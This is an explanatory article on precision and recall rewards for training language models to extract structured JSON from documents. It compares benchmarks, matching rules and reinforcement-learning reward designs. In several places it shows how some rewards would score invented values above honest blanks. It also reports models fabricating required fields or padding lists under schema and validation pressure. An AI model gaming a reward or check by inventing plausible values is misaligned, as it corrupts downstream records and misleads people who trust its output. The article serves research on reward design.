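# Precision and recall rewards for structured output: trading invented fields against missing ones

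## How extraction fails and how a reward scores it

Precision and recall rewards are scores used to train language models to turn documents into structured records. Precision is the share of a record's entries that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct entries that the record includes. A model that is unsure of an entry can often improve one score only by risking the other. So a developer who combines the two into a single reward is also deciding how heavily to penalize inventing an entry compared with leaving one out.

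The task itself is easy to describe. A company receives invoices, contracts or insurance claims that people wrote for other people, and its software needs certain items from each in a fixed format. That format is usually JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs names with values. The developer gives a language model the document and a schema, which specifies the fields that a record may or must contain and the type of each. A field is one named slot together with its value. The blog post *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) works with military press releases. One of them, datelined Kabul, concerns three suspected insurgents whom Afghan and coalition troops detained in Kandahar in February 2011. The record for it has four fields:

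```
{"date": "2011-02-20",
 "province": "Kandahar",
 "event_type": "detention",
 "detained_count": 3}
```

The developer scores a model's output by comparing it with a reference record, one that a person made or that the developer trusts for some other reason.

One schema normally covers several types of document, so many documents don't have a value for every field. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, collected 10,656 images of receipts and tickets and defined the same 19 fields for all of them. One field is the place of departure, which should be left blank for a restaurant receipt. For every field, then, a model has to determine whether the document contains a value and, if so, what it is.

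### Three kinds of error

Suppose the press-release schema has a fifth field, for the number of people killed, and the release doesn't mention any deaths. A model that writes 2 there produces a hallucinated field, a value where the document gives none. A model that leaves the province blank produces an omitted field, since the release names the province. A model that takes "Kabul" from the dateline produces a wrong value, one that differs from the answer in the document.

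Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, draw the same distinctions and add structural errors, where the output is not valid JSON or nests its parts wrongly. Their benchmark, which the company Contextual AI released in February 2026, consists of 35 PDF documents with schemas and human-made reference records. The documents range from sports results, with 12 schema fields, to company filings, with 369. Six leading models of 2025 attempted all of them. Among the outputs that were valid JSON, 72.9% of fields passed, but this overstates the models' overall accuracy because the valid outputs came mostly from the easier documents.

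Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, counted errors by type when three models from 2024 extracted data from 36 clinical studies. Missing and incorrect data made up 91.4% of the errors. In the first session, ChatGPT-4o made 79 errors on background items such as study design and eligibility criteria: 46 missing, 21 incorrect, 2 fabricated and 10 of other kinds. Of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 52 errors, 11 were fabrications. Fabrication looks rare in these counts, probably in part because published trials usually report their design and eligibility criteria, which leaves few blanks for a model to fill wrongly.

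### A value, a null and a missing key

A model can leave a JSON field blank either by setting it to the special value null, which states explicitly that there is no value, or by omitting the field's name (the "key") from the record. Ferguson and colleagues therefore track three states for each field: present, null and missing.

A missing key can mean either that the source never discussed the attribute or that the model failed to capture it. This ambiguity arose in *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset that a language model helped to extract from research articles on cold spray, a metal-coating process. An explicit null is less ambiguous because it shows that the model addressed the field, but it can still be false. Ferguson and colleagues define an omission as a missing key where the reference record has a value. A null in the same place loses the same information, so the term "omitted field" covers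 both.

Some projects don't distinguish all three states. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) requires its model, which reads document images, to return exactly the requested keys, with an empty string for anything missing. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the other benchmark of that name, requires null for any field that the document leaves unanswered and scores a missing key as null. This is reasonable for grading, but it discards a clue about why the field is blank.

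Some schemas don't let a model leave a field blank, which can make it invent values far more often. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave thirteen models social media posts with counts of likes and replies but without the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting. The only honest answer was that there was no evidence. In free prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials. With a JSON schema that allowed null or "insufficient evidence", it never did. With a schema that required a sentiment and allowed neither option, it invented one in all 40 trials.

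Allowing blank fields stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing reactions, but it did not stop most of the other models. All nine open-weight models tested still invented reactions in 60 to 100% of trials when they could leave the field blank. When the fields were required, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the format every time, Opus 4.8 mostly refused, and Sonnet 4.6 filled in the fields in 90% of trials. Usman concludes that this restraint comes from training, not size. The experiment did not examine how the models were trained, so this is an inference from the pattern, though it seems a likely one. If it is right, changing the reward is one way developers can reduce invented fields.

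### What each error costs

Ferguson and colleagues write that a hallucination may bring false information into whatever system uses the record, while an omission loses true information. An invented due date on an invoice, for example, enters the payment system looking like a real one, and a format check will not catch it. If the due date is blank instead, the software can detect that and send the invoice to a clerk.

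However, invented content can be easier to check than missing content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, points out that a checker can cite the text of an invented statement but has nothing to cite for an omission. A panel in the study reviewed candidate errors and confirmed 24.6% of the suspected fabrications and 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Gaps are easier to spot in a JSON record than in a prose note, since the schema lists every field and a null marks each empty one. But someone still has to search the whole document to find out whether it had the value.

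Clinical notes also give a rough measure of relative harm. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 model-written notes against consultation transcripts. The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They found 191 hallucinated sentences, 84 of them major (44%), and 1,712 omitted sentences, 286 of them major (16.7%). A hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major, but major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A developer who looked only at the severity of each error would have focused on reducing hallucinations, although omissions accounted for more of the major errors. These notes are prose summaries, and the proportions could be very different for invoices or tax forms.

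None of this gives a general rule for how heavily to penalize invented fields relative to missing ones. *Reward design for RL* leaves the choice to the application: the reward should punish a made-up value more than a missing one if it does more damage, and blanks are tolerable where "I don't know" is a safe answer.

### Precision and recall

Both measures come from information retrieval, the study of search systems. They entered extraction through the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations in which research groups tested programs that filled in templates from written reports. Chinchor, in *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics* (1991), describes recall as the completeness of a filled template and precision as its accuracy, and offers a mnemonic for precision: each filled slot is a dart, and precision is the number of bull's-eyes relative to the number of darts thrown. In terms of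 fields:

- Precision (P) = correct fields ÷ fields output
- Recall (R) = correct fields ÷ fields in the reference record

Only fields with a value count in either denominator. It helps to write the formulas out by type of error. Let C be the number of correct fields, W the number of wrong values, H the number of hallucinated fields and O the number of omitted fields. Then

$$P = \frac{C}{C + W + H} \qquad R = \frac{C}{C + W + O}$$

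*MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics* (Chinchor and Sundheim, 1993) uses the same counts under the names incorrect, spurious and missing, and gives half credit for near matches. A hallucinated field lowers only precision, while an omitted field lowers only recall. A wrong value lowers both, because the model has added a false value and failed to extract the correct one. Replacing an omission with a wrong guess therefore lowers precision without raising recall.

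Chinchor and Sundheim deliberately left correct blanks out of both formulas. They could not tell whether a program left a slot blank because it had determined there was nothing to enter or because it had failed to determine anything, and they worried that weak programs that left most slots blank would benefit unfairly.

### From a score to a trained model

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate reference records. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct record for a document. The model can learn to write nulls if the reference records contain them. But it does not write its own record during SFT, so the objective cannot count omitted fields or penalize an invented tax number more than a missing one. According to the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), token-by-token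 imitation provides only a weak signal about failures such as omissions on long pages. Wang and colleagues add that after SFT, models often still struggle to balance recall against suppressing hallucinations, and they use a second stage of training to address this.

That second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes outputs and is trained to favour those that score well. *FinixDoc* (2026), on a model for financial documents, describes this as a change from pure imitation to directly optimising usefulness for the task. FinixDoc, OvisOCR2 and Wang and colleagues all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 of them in the original work, and a program or another model scores each one. An output's advantage is its score minus the group's average,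 divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. In the basic version, every token in an output receives the same advantage, so the invented fields in a record that scores well are reinforced as much as the correct ones. *DeepSeekMath* also reports that this training made correct answers more frequent among a model's samples, without raising the share of problems for which at least one sample was correct. If extraction behaves the same way, the reward mostly changes which of its existing habits the model favours.

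### A twelve-field invoice

Suppose a schema has 12 fields and an invoice gives values for 8 of them, omitting the purchase order number, discount, delivery date and bank reference. The model produces two records. Output A fills 6 fields, all correctly, and leaves 6 blank. Output B fills all 12, with the 8 available values correct and the other 4 invented.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
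| Fields filled | 6 | 12 |
| Correct fields | 6 | 8 |
| Hallucinated fields | 0 | 4 |
| Omitted fields | 2 | 0 |
| Correct blanks | 4 | 0 |
| Precision | 6 ÷ 6 = 1.00 | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 |
| Recall | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1.00 |

If these two records made up a GRPO group and the reward were precision alone, A would score above the average and B below it, and training would push the model towards caution. Recall alone would have the opposite effect. Neither measure is safe as the whole reward, because a record with one correct field and eleven blanks also has a precision of 1.00, and B's four invented fields don't lower its recall. Developers therefore combine the two in a weighted sum or an F-score, and which record scores higher depends on how they combine them.

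Whether A or B should score higher depends on how the record will be used. In an accounts department where a clerk looks up every blank, A requires six searches, two of which find a value, and the finished record is then correct. B looks complete, but nothing in it marks the four invented values, so the clerk would have to check all twelve fields to find them. In a search index that helps staff find old invoices, B could easily be better, because a false entry produces a stray result that someone ignores, while a missing one can hide the invoice they need.

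## Valid JSON, complete JSON and correct JSON

Output B, the invoice record with four invented values, can pass every format check. It is valid because it parses and fits the schema. For example, if the schema requires the purchase order number to be a string, an invented "PO-44817" meets that requirement. B is also complete, because it has all twelve keys it should have. But it isn't correct, because a third of its values are made up.

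Software can check validity from the record and the schema alone, without the invoice. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft of a standard for writing schemas, allows a record to be accepted or rejected only on the basis of the schema and the record itself. A nearly empty record can therefore be valid. *Record Sufficiency*, a 2026 study of formats for documenting decisions, describes a test of a record in which every field was as empty as the schema allowed. The record passed even though all 19 substantive fields were blank.

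Current models produce valid JSON much more reliably than correct JSON. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) scored 21 models separately on validity, completeness and correctness. GPT-5.4's outputs were valid 99.3% of the time and contained 98.8% of the places for values in the reference records, but only 79.8% of the values matched. The matching was strict ("United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American"), so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

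### ThinkJSON and the length of a record

Some early reinforcement learning work on JSON combined these properties into one number. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained ThinkJSON, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to convert manufacturing documents into JSON. Their main reward works as follows:

1. Extract the answer from the model's output and parse it. If that fails, the reward is 0.
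2. List every key that appears in the output or the reference record, and compute the fraction whose values match.
3. Divide the length of the shorter record by the length of the longer one.
4. Average the two results and round to one decimal place.

Before rounding, with $\ell_a$ and $\ell_g$ as the lengths of the answer and the reference record, this gives

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{matching key-value pairs}}{\text{keys in either record}} + \frac{\min(\ell_a, \ell_g)}{\max(\ell_a, \ell_g)}\right)$$

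Suppose every record leaves out the keys of blank fields (other ways of treating blanks give different scores). The invoice's reference record then has 8 keys, Output A has 6 and Output B has 12. If all entries are about equally long, A gets 6/8 on both parts and B gets 8/12 on both, so their rewards are 0.75 and 0.67, which round to 0.8 and 0.7.

In the notation of the previous section, the matching fraction is C / (C + W + H + O). A wrong value and an omitted field lower it equally, so when the invoice gives a value, omitting the field never scores better than guessing. The length term also rewards guessing, since any value brings a short record closer to the right length.

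Agarwal and colleagues describe the length term as a measure of structural completeness. A record that leaves out half the fields will usually be too short, so length does carry some information about coverage. But it carries none about which fields are present or where their values came from, and an omitted field and an invented one can cancel out. Compare part of a reference record with an invented version:

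```
{"invoice_number": "INV-20871", "due_date": "2026-03-14", "total": 1480.52}
{"invoice_number": "INV-63094", "due_date": "2026-08-02", "total": 9275.15}
```

The two lines have the same keys and the same number of characters. If the model invents all eight values in this way, it gets 0 for matching and 1 for length, a reward of 0.5. A record with only three fields, all correct, gets about 3/8 on both parts, which rounds to 0.4. The training step, as published, uses only each output's rank within its group, so it would favour the invented record over the correct but incomplete one.

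Agarwal and colleagues used a second reward, which is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and answer between the prescribed markers and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on the content, so the invented record would get full marks here too.

This probably did less damage in ThinkJSON's training than it would with real invoices. The training texts were generated from fully populated records, and the model that wrote them was told to include all the data, so there should almost always have been a value to find. But this also left ThinkJSON with few examples of when to leave a field blank.

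On a test of about 6,500 rows, ThinkJSON mapped 62.41% of fields correctly on average, compared with 42.88% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.43% for the far larger DeepSeek R1. These averages don't separate wrong values from invented and missing ones. ThinkJSON also went through supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the length term.

### RL-Struct and missing keys

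Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, used separate reward terms for validity, completeness and correctness, then removed some of the terms one at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write recipes as JSON objects with ingredients, steps and nutritional information. The validity term is 1 if the output parses, and the structure term is 1 if every mandatory key is present. The format term gives up to 0.8 for putting the JSON in a labelled code block, and the correctness term measures word overlap with the reference. Both of these terms have a weight of 0.5. Outputs that are too short or too long receive a small penalty.

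| Reward used in training | Valid JSON (%) | Structural accuracy (%) | Content accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 92.1 | 89.7 | 84.5 |
| Without validity | 68.3 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| Without structure | 90.5 | 45.6 | 85.0 |
| Without format | 88.2 | 87.1 | 84.2 |

With a reward for validity but no structure term, the model still wrote JSON that parsed about nine times in ten, but it left out required keys such as "steps", and structural accuracy fell by almost half.

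Content accuracy barely changed, which would be odd if whole parts of the recipes had disappeared. That score combines word overlap with a GPT-4 grade and ignores key names. The model may have put the same text under other keys, or the score may be insensitive to missing content.

The ablation has no run without the correctness term, so it gives little evidence about what makes values right. Under the published formulas, a recipe with valid JSON and all the right keys but no correct content would earn 2.4 of a possible 2.9 points. Hu and Wu use "hallucination" to mean invented keys, not invented values, and report that it fell from 14.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 1.5%. The model was writing recipes on request, so there was no source document for it to contradict. When they examined failed outputs from the trained model by hand, most were valid JSON with wrong values or had minor formatting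 faults.

### A finer validator, still without the document

A pass-or-fail validity reward gives a weak model almost no signal about how to improve, because one missing bracket makes a long record unparseable and the model nearly always fails. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces this reward with a validator that gives partial credit for the share of output tokens that are correct under the schema. If the text breaks at some point, the validator splits the string there, pads the break and checks the rest.

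In a short comparison using Llama 3.2 3B, the finer validator raised the score on SchemaBench, the paper's own benchmark of about 40,000 schemas, from 28.51% to 35.59%, while a pass-or-fail reward raised it to 31.15%. Longer training with the full method, which also has the model write comments about the structure as it goes, reached 72.50%.

The validator can't check whether a value is true. In SchemaBench's generation tasks, the model receives a schema without a source document and makes up content to fit. Lu and colleagues show a record that fails because the name "John Doe" is shorter than the schema's ten-character minimum, though a longer invented name would have passed.

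The validator is also better at detecting errors in what the model wrote than at detecting omissions. Its score is a share of the generated tokens, and a missing key adds no tokens to mark as wrong. In that respect the score is closer to precision than to recall, although it measures fit to the schema rather than correctness.

Lu and colleagues also provide some evidence on correctness by testing whether models could answer ordinary reasoning questions in JSON. The full training made Llama 3.1 8B far better at fitting schemas but not noticeably better at getting answers right. Its score on the generation tasks rose from 36.45% to 79.67%, well above GPT-4o's 61.06%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.91% to 90.90%, and its accuracy on the three other question sets changed by less than three points.

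### Adding or multiplying the terms

Developers still use rewards for format alone. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes one that gives 1 for valid JSON with all required keys and the right types, 0.5 for valid JSON with missing keys or wrong types, and 0 otherwise. Output B would get 1. This kind of reward is auxiliary in the training schedule and can be dropped later, leaving only the primary reward.

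The trouble with adding a format term to a correctness term is that a model can collect the first without earning the second. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), on a model that converts documents, images, audio and video into JSON, multiplies them instead. An output that can't be decoded or has no main content gets 0. Otherwise the reward is, in slightly simplified form,

$$R = \text{format} \times (1 - 0.6\,P_{\text{repeat}}) \times (1 - 0.7\,P_{\text{under}}) \times \text{accuracy}$$

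where the two penalties are for repetition and for incomplete coverage. A perfectly formatted record with no correct values now earns nothing, whereas it earned 0.5 under ThinkJSON's main reward. There is no separate penalty for invented fields, so the accuracy term has to catch them.

Multiplication brings back the problem that Lu and colleagues were trying to solve. If every output in a GRPO group fails to parse, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. The Youtu team uses supervised fine-tuning so that most outputs are well-formed before reinforcement learning begins.

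### When a required field has no answer

The validity term seems incomplete, and it can also do harm when the schema requires a field whose value isn't in the document.

In JSON Schema, "required" applies to the key. The key must be present, but its value can be null if the field's type allows it. A developer can therefore require the purchase order number in either of two ways:

```
"purchase_order": {"type": "string"}
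"purchase_order": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
```

If an invoice has no purchase order number, a model following the first definition must write some string or violate the schema, whereas the second definition allows null.

The distinction matters in practice because some systems don't let developers make a key optional. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to its feature for making responses follow a schema, says that all fields must be required and recommends allowing null to imitate an optional field. It also warns that trying to follow the schema can make the model hallucinate when the input is unrelated to it. Ferguson and colleagues note that a model can skip a difficult field when given an ordinary prompt, but a structured-output mode forces it to emit every mandatory field.

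A validity reward would create similar pressure during training. In the experiments with unanswerable questions described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in prose when the schema required an answer, and GPT-5.5 filled in an invented one. A validity reward would give the refusal 0 and the invented answer 1. If both responses appeared in the same GRPO group, training would push the model towards inventing answers. This is a prediction from how the reward works, since Usman did not train any models.

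The type of field also affects whether a model invents a value. Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for calls that no one had transcribed. The model invented a customer sentiment in all 20 trials, because that field accepted only values from a fixed list. It never invented a customer quote, because the quote field accepted any string and the model could write that no quote was available.

Sometimes prompts include instructions to use filler values. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting records from images, instructs models to fill an unanswerable required field with the schema's default if it has one, or with the first permitted value if the field has a fixed list. Free-text fields usually get a "#", which downstream software can recognise as filler. But a currency field filled with "EUR" because it came first in the list looks like a real answer.

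Lists can have the same problem. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave eight open-weight models documents with fewer items than the schema's minimum. Just showing the minimum in the prompt raised the share of overlong lists from 34.5% to 55.4%. When asked for at least three requests from an email that contained one, Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, another sentence and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Most of the padding was text from the document, so about half of it would pass a check that each entry occurs in the source.

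Their results also suggest that insisting on valid output can lead models to pad their lists. Sending the validation error back to Qwen3.5-9B and asking again raised its share of padded lists from 10% to 69%. Telling the models that fewer items were fine removed the padding effect on average, but they then missed more of the true items.

Permitting a blank lets a model give an answer that is both valid and honest, but the model may still invent a value. When Barali and Paudel enforced the minimum during generation, 90.1% of lists were padded, and allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced this only to 51.0%. The problem was more extreme in Usman's test, where software restricted the output of five open-weight models to valid JSON. Every field allowed null or "insufficient evidence", yet in 200 trials the models never used either for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. They used one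 of these answers 12 times for the level of controversy, so they were able to produce them. For models like these, the schema has to allow null and the reward has to be higher for a correct null than for an invented value.

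## What counts as a correct, extra or missing field

The precision and recall formulas given earlier leave correct nulls out of both denominators, so a model gets no direct credit for writing one, though other scoring programs do give credit. Before computing either measure, a developer has to decide how to treat correct nulls, what counts as one entry, when two values match, and which list item in the output to compare with which item in the reference record. These choices can reverse the ranking of Outputs A and B before the developer picks a precision weight.

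### Choosing the unit

The field is the obvious unit to count in a flat invoice record, but many records are nested. An invoice may have a supplier with a name and address, plus a list of line items that each have a description, quantity and price. A program can count the whole list as one field, count each line item, or count every value separately. To count values separately, it identifies each one by its key path, the sequence of names that leads to it, such as supplier, address, city.

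*KIEval* (Khang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) scores one restaurant receipt in three ways. The receipt lists six dishes with their prices. The model finds all six dishes and five of the prices, but it puts one price in a group of its own instead of with its dish.

- Counting single values and ignoring the groups, all 11 values in the output are correct and the reference has 12. The F1 score, which is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of entries in both records, is 22/23, or 95.65%.
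- Counting single values within matched groups, the stray price is an error. The authors' own metric divides the correct entries by the correct entries plus the corrections needed, which gives 10/13, or 76.92%.
- Counting a dish and its price as one unit, the same metric gives 4/7, or 57.14%.

The strictest score suits a database of dishes and prices, where a price without a dish is useless. The missing dish would matter very little to someone who only wants to add up the prices.

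Where there is no fixed schema, a common unit is the triple of subject, relation and object. In *Web-Scale Script-Based SCRIBES*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to write scripts that extract triples from groups of similar web pages. One script, for a page about a fund's regulatory filing, had a precision of 50.0% and a recall of 53.3%, which corresponds to 16 matches among 32 extracted triples and 30 reference triples. It missed two addresses and produced some triples with no object. It also used the filing as the subject throughout, even for facts about a particular class of shares, so a correct ticker symbol can still be part of an incorrect triple.

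The unit also affects how much each part of a record matters. *Extract-0* (2025), which describes a reward for document extraction, averages similarity over fields, so a list of 40 line items counts as much as the invoice number. Counting every value instead would make those 40 items outweigh the other fields. *LitXBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting experiments from materials science papers, sets the weights by hand, with measurements making up half of the overall F1, process conditions 20%, and materials and microstructures 15% each.

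*Typhoon OCR 2* (Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues, 2026) uses key paths as the unit in a training reward. The model reads Thai, English and Chinese documents, and one of its 12 reinforcement learning tasks is to turn a chart into JSON. The reward for this task is the F1 over key paths with matching values. An entry is correct only if both its path and its value match the reference, so if the model names a series "Gini" where the reference has "Gini Coefficient", every number in that series counts as both an extra entry and a missing one. Each type of structural fault reduces the reward by 10%, up to 40%, and an output that hits the length limit without finishing gets 0.

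The average chart-to-JSON reward fell from 0.867 in the first 100 training steps to 0.796 in the last 100, while the average over all tasks rose from 0.786 to 0.817. The drop is only weak evidence against the reward, because each chart-to-JSON average covers about 31 charts, and the two sets of charts differ. The run produced 1,240 chart-to-JSON outputs in 500 steps, at eight per prompt. Nonesung and colleagues warn that small changes may reflect which prompts came up. The reward for a related task, turning charts into tables, was an F1 over table cells, and it rose slightly, from 0.670 to 0.698.

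### When two values match

The strictest rule requires a value to equal the reference value after some normalization. ExtractBench (Zhang et al., July 2026) converts dates to one format and collapses extra spaces, then requires nearly all values to be identical. It allows no tolerance for numbers, and the string "1,000" does not match the number 1000. To keep this fair, the reference can list several acceptable readings of an ambiguous field.

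Nonesung and colleagues accept chart numbers within 5% of the reference, which makes sense because anyone reading a value off a chart is estimating. But on the invoice, the same tolerance would accept 1,420.00 when the total is 1,480.52.

Fuzzy matching gives partial credit for similar text, so a model doesn't lose all credit for a mismatch between "ice-cream" and "ice cream". But Khang and colleagues point out that "7000" and "1000" also differ by only one character. Invented values can earn partial credit too. The real and invented records compared earlier had the invoice numbers INV-20871 and INV-63094. These share a prefix and a zero, so the character-matching ratio that Liu and colleagues use would give the invented number a similarity of 0.56.

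Liu and colleagues use this ratio in training because it takes much less computation than asking a language model whether each pair of triples means the same thing. They compared the two methods on ten untrained baselines. The fuzzy F1 was 8.5 to 20 points higher than the judged F1 for every baseline, but the two scores were strongly correlated (0.957), so they ranked the systems similarly.

That is only partly reassuring, because a score can rank whole systems well and still misrank the similar outputs within a GRPO group. Recall alone could mislead even when comparing whole systems. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B had higher fuzzy recall when it wrote scripts (52.3%) than when it extracted triples directly from the page text (46.5%), but the judge scored the script method lower (24.7% against 33.2%).

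### Pairing the items of a list

Before a program can compare two lists, it has to pair their items. Pairing by position is simple, but if the model skips the first of ten line items, every later item is paired with the wrong one. Most of the scoring programs here therefore look for the best one-to-one pairing, regardless of order.

Suppose an invoice has two line items, and the model gets some values wrong and copies others from the wrong line:

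| | Item | Quantity | Unit price | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | Lamp | 2 | 40 | 20% |
| Reference 2 | Chair | 5 | 60 | 20% |
| Output X | Lamp | 2 | 45 | 5% |
| Output Y | Chair | 2 | 40 | 20% |

X matches two values in Reference 1 and none in Reference 2. Y matches three values in Reference 1 and two in Reference 2.

A greedy method takes the best single pair first. It matches Y with Reference 1, which gives three correct values, and then X with Reference 2, which gives none, so 3 out of 8 values are correct. An optimal method compares complete pairings and matches lamp with lamp and chair with chair, which gives 4 out of 8. For the same output, precision and recall are both 0.375 under the greedy method and 0.5 under the optimal one.

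The usual method for optimal pairing is the Hungarian algorithm, which Khang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and *LitXBench* use. Liu and colleagues use optimal pairing for evaluation but greedy pairing in training, because the optimal method can take too long when a page has many triples. They also stop the calculation after 60 seconds and extrapolate from the average similarity of the pairs found so far. The extrapolation probably overstates the score, mainly for very long outputs, because the greedy method finds the best pairs first.

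Despite these shortcuts, the training improved both precision and recall. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without the training, given two worked examples and up to three attempts at a script, had a judged precision of 27.2% and recall of 18.6%. After training on 34 small groups of annotated pages, a model of the same size reached 31.5% precision and 29.9% recall. Most of the gain was in recall. The comparison isn't exact, because the trained model did not get the worked examples or retries.

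Even an optimal pairing can give too much credit. If the model misses one line item and invents another, the program may pair the two and give credit for a tax rate that happens to match. *Extract-0* limits this by pairing list items only if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

The score also depends on what the program divides by after pairing. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026) describes a reward for turning Japanese documents into JSON. The largest component, with a weight of 0.45, averages text similarity over the text elements in the reference and gives 0 to any that the model missed. This works like recall, so if the reference has ten paragraphs and the model produces those ten and an invented eleventh, the component doesn't fall.

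### Why a wrong value costs twice

Take a list of ten line items, with the whole item as the unit. The model makes one mistake:

| Mistake | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct ÷ (correct + corrections) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item missing | 9/9 | 9/10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| One extra item | 10/11 | 10/10 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| One item wrong | 9/10 | 9/10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The pattern is the same as for single fields: only the wrong item lowers both measures.

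In *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, Manning (2006) objected to this double penalty for programs that find and label names in text. A program that finds a name but gets its label or boundaries wrong loses at least two points, whereas one that misses the name entirely loses only one. Training for F1 should therefore teach a program to propose nothing when it is moderately unsure. Of the 887 errors that Manning's own system made on a standard test, 649 were of the kinds penalized at least twice. Any reward that rises with both precision and recall has the same problem, including a plain average of the two.

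Manning thought it was backwards to penalize a wrong value twice and a missing one only once, because marking "the Leeds stadium" slightly wrongly is usually better than missing it. The double penalty may be right for an invoice's due date, since a wrong date is harder to catch than a blank. Whether it is a fault depends on what the wrong values are like.

Khang and colleagues object instead that each of the three mistakes in the table takes a person one edit to fix, so the score should penalize them about equally. The last column of the table follows their alternative score, which counts a wrong value as one correction. This is a fair estimate of the number of edits, but it leaves out the work of finding the mistakes.

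Their score was meant for evaluation, but it is the same fraction as the matching part of ThinkJSON's reward. If it were used as a training reward, it would also never score a blank higher than a guess when the document gives a value.

*From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) reports Key Recall, which measures whether the model found the annotated fields, and two other scores that measure whether the values were right. A developer can then see whether a model is missing fields or misreading them, which a single F1 score doesn't show. All of these scores cover only the annotated fields, so a model gets no credit for a correct value that is missing from the reference record.

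### When precision and recall are the same number

Zhang and colleagues put every single-value field of the schema into both denominators, whether or not the document has a value for it. Their rules are as follows:

| Reference | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Same value | Correct in both measures |
| Value | Different value | Error in both |
| Value | Null or missing key | Error in both |
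| Null | Null or missing key | Correct in both |
| Null | Value | Error in both |
| List of records | Some records missing | Lowers recall only |
| List of records | Extra or duplicate records | Lowers precision only |

For the twelve-field invoice, both denominators are now 12. Output A has six correct values and four correct nulls, so it scores 10/12 on both precision and recall. Output B has eight correct values and four invented ones, so it scores 8/12 on both.

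Under the earlier formulas, A had better precision and B had better recall, so a developer could make either one score higher by changing the precision weight. Here the weight has no effect, and A scores higher than B at every setting. With 90% of the weight on precision, A's reward is 0.9 × 10/12 + 0.1 × 10/12 = 10/12, and with 10% it is also 10/12.

The same is true of any schema with a fixed set of single-value fields when scored this way. The output and the reference always have the same number of fields, so precision and recall are both the share of fields that are right. An omitted field, a wrong value and a hallucinated field each reduce the number of correct fields by one, so a developer who considers an invented due date five times as bad as a blank one can't express that by adjusting the balance between precision and recall.

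Giving credit for correct nulls also rewards blank records, the concern that led Chinchor and Sundheim to leave correct blanks out. A completely blank record would score 4/12 on the invoice and 0.90 on a tax form where 90 of 100 fields are normally empty. This matters less in GRPO than in a published benchmark, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels any credit that every output in the group receives.

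Lists of records are the exception. Zhang and colleagues ran 14 extraction systems on 370 business documents. On documents of up to ten pages, precision and recall were within 1.5 points of each other for 13 of the 14 systems. On documents of more than 50 pages, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7% but a recall of only 26.5%, because it left out most of the records. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps to systems stopping before the end of a long list, and one of their documents has 26,725 rows. The precision weight matters again for lists like these, since a reward that leans towards precision does little to discourage a model from stopping early.

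### How the reference record writes its blanks

In *Agents-K1*, Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO to extract information from scientific papers. The reward gives up to 0.3 for format and valid JSON and up to 0.7 for an F1 score. To compute F1, the program compares sets of pairs (a type and a lower-cased name) for lists of names, and sets of triples for relations. Because these are sets, repeating a correct entry does not lower the score, whereas Zhang and colleagues count surplus records against precision.

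For long nested records, the program works as follows:

1. Take each top-level key in the reference record.
2. List all key paths and values under that key, in both the output and the reference, leaving out placeholders such as "N/A" and null.
3. Compute the F1 between the two sets, treating two empty sets as a perfect match.
4. Average the results over the reference's top-level keys.

Applied to the invoice, these steps give three different results, depending on how the reference record is laid out:

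| Layout of the reference record | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 top-level keys, with null for the four blanks | 10/12 = 0.83 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| 8 top-level keys, with the blank fields left out | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| All fields nested under one key, "invoice" | 12/14 = 0.86 | 16/20 = 0.80 |

(The outputs follow the same nesting as the reference.)

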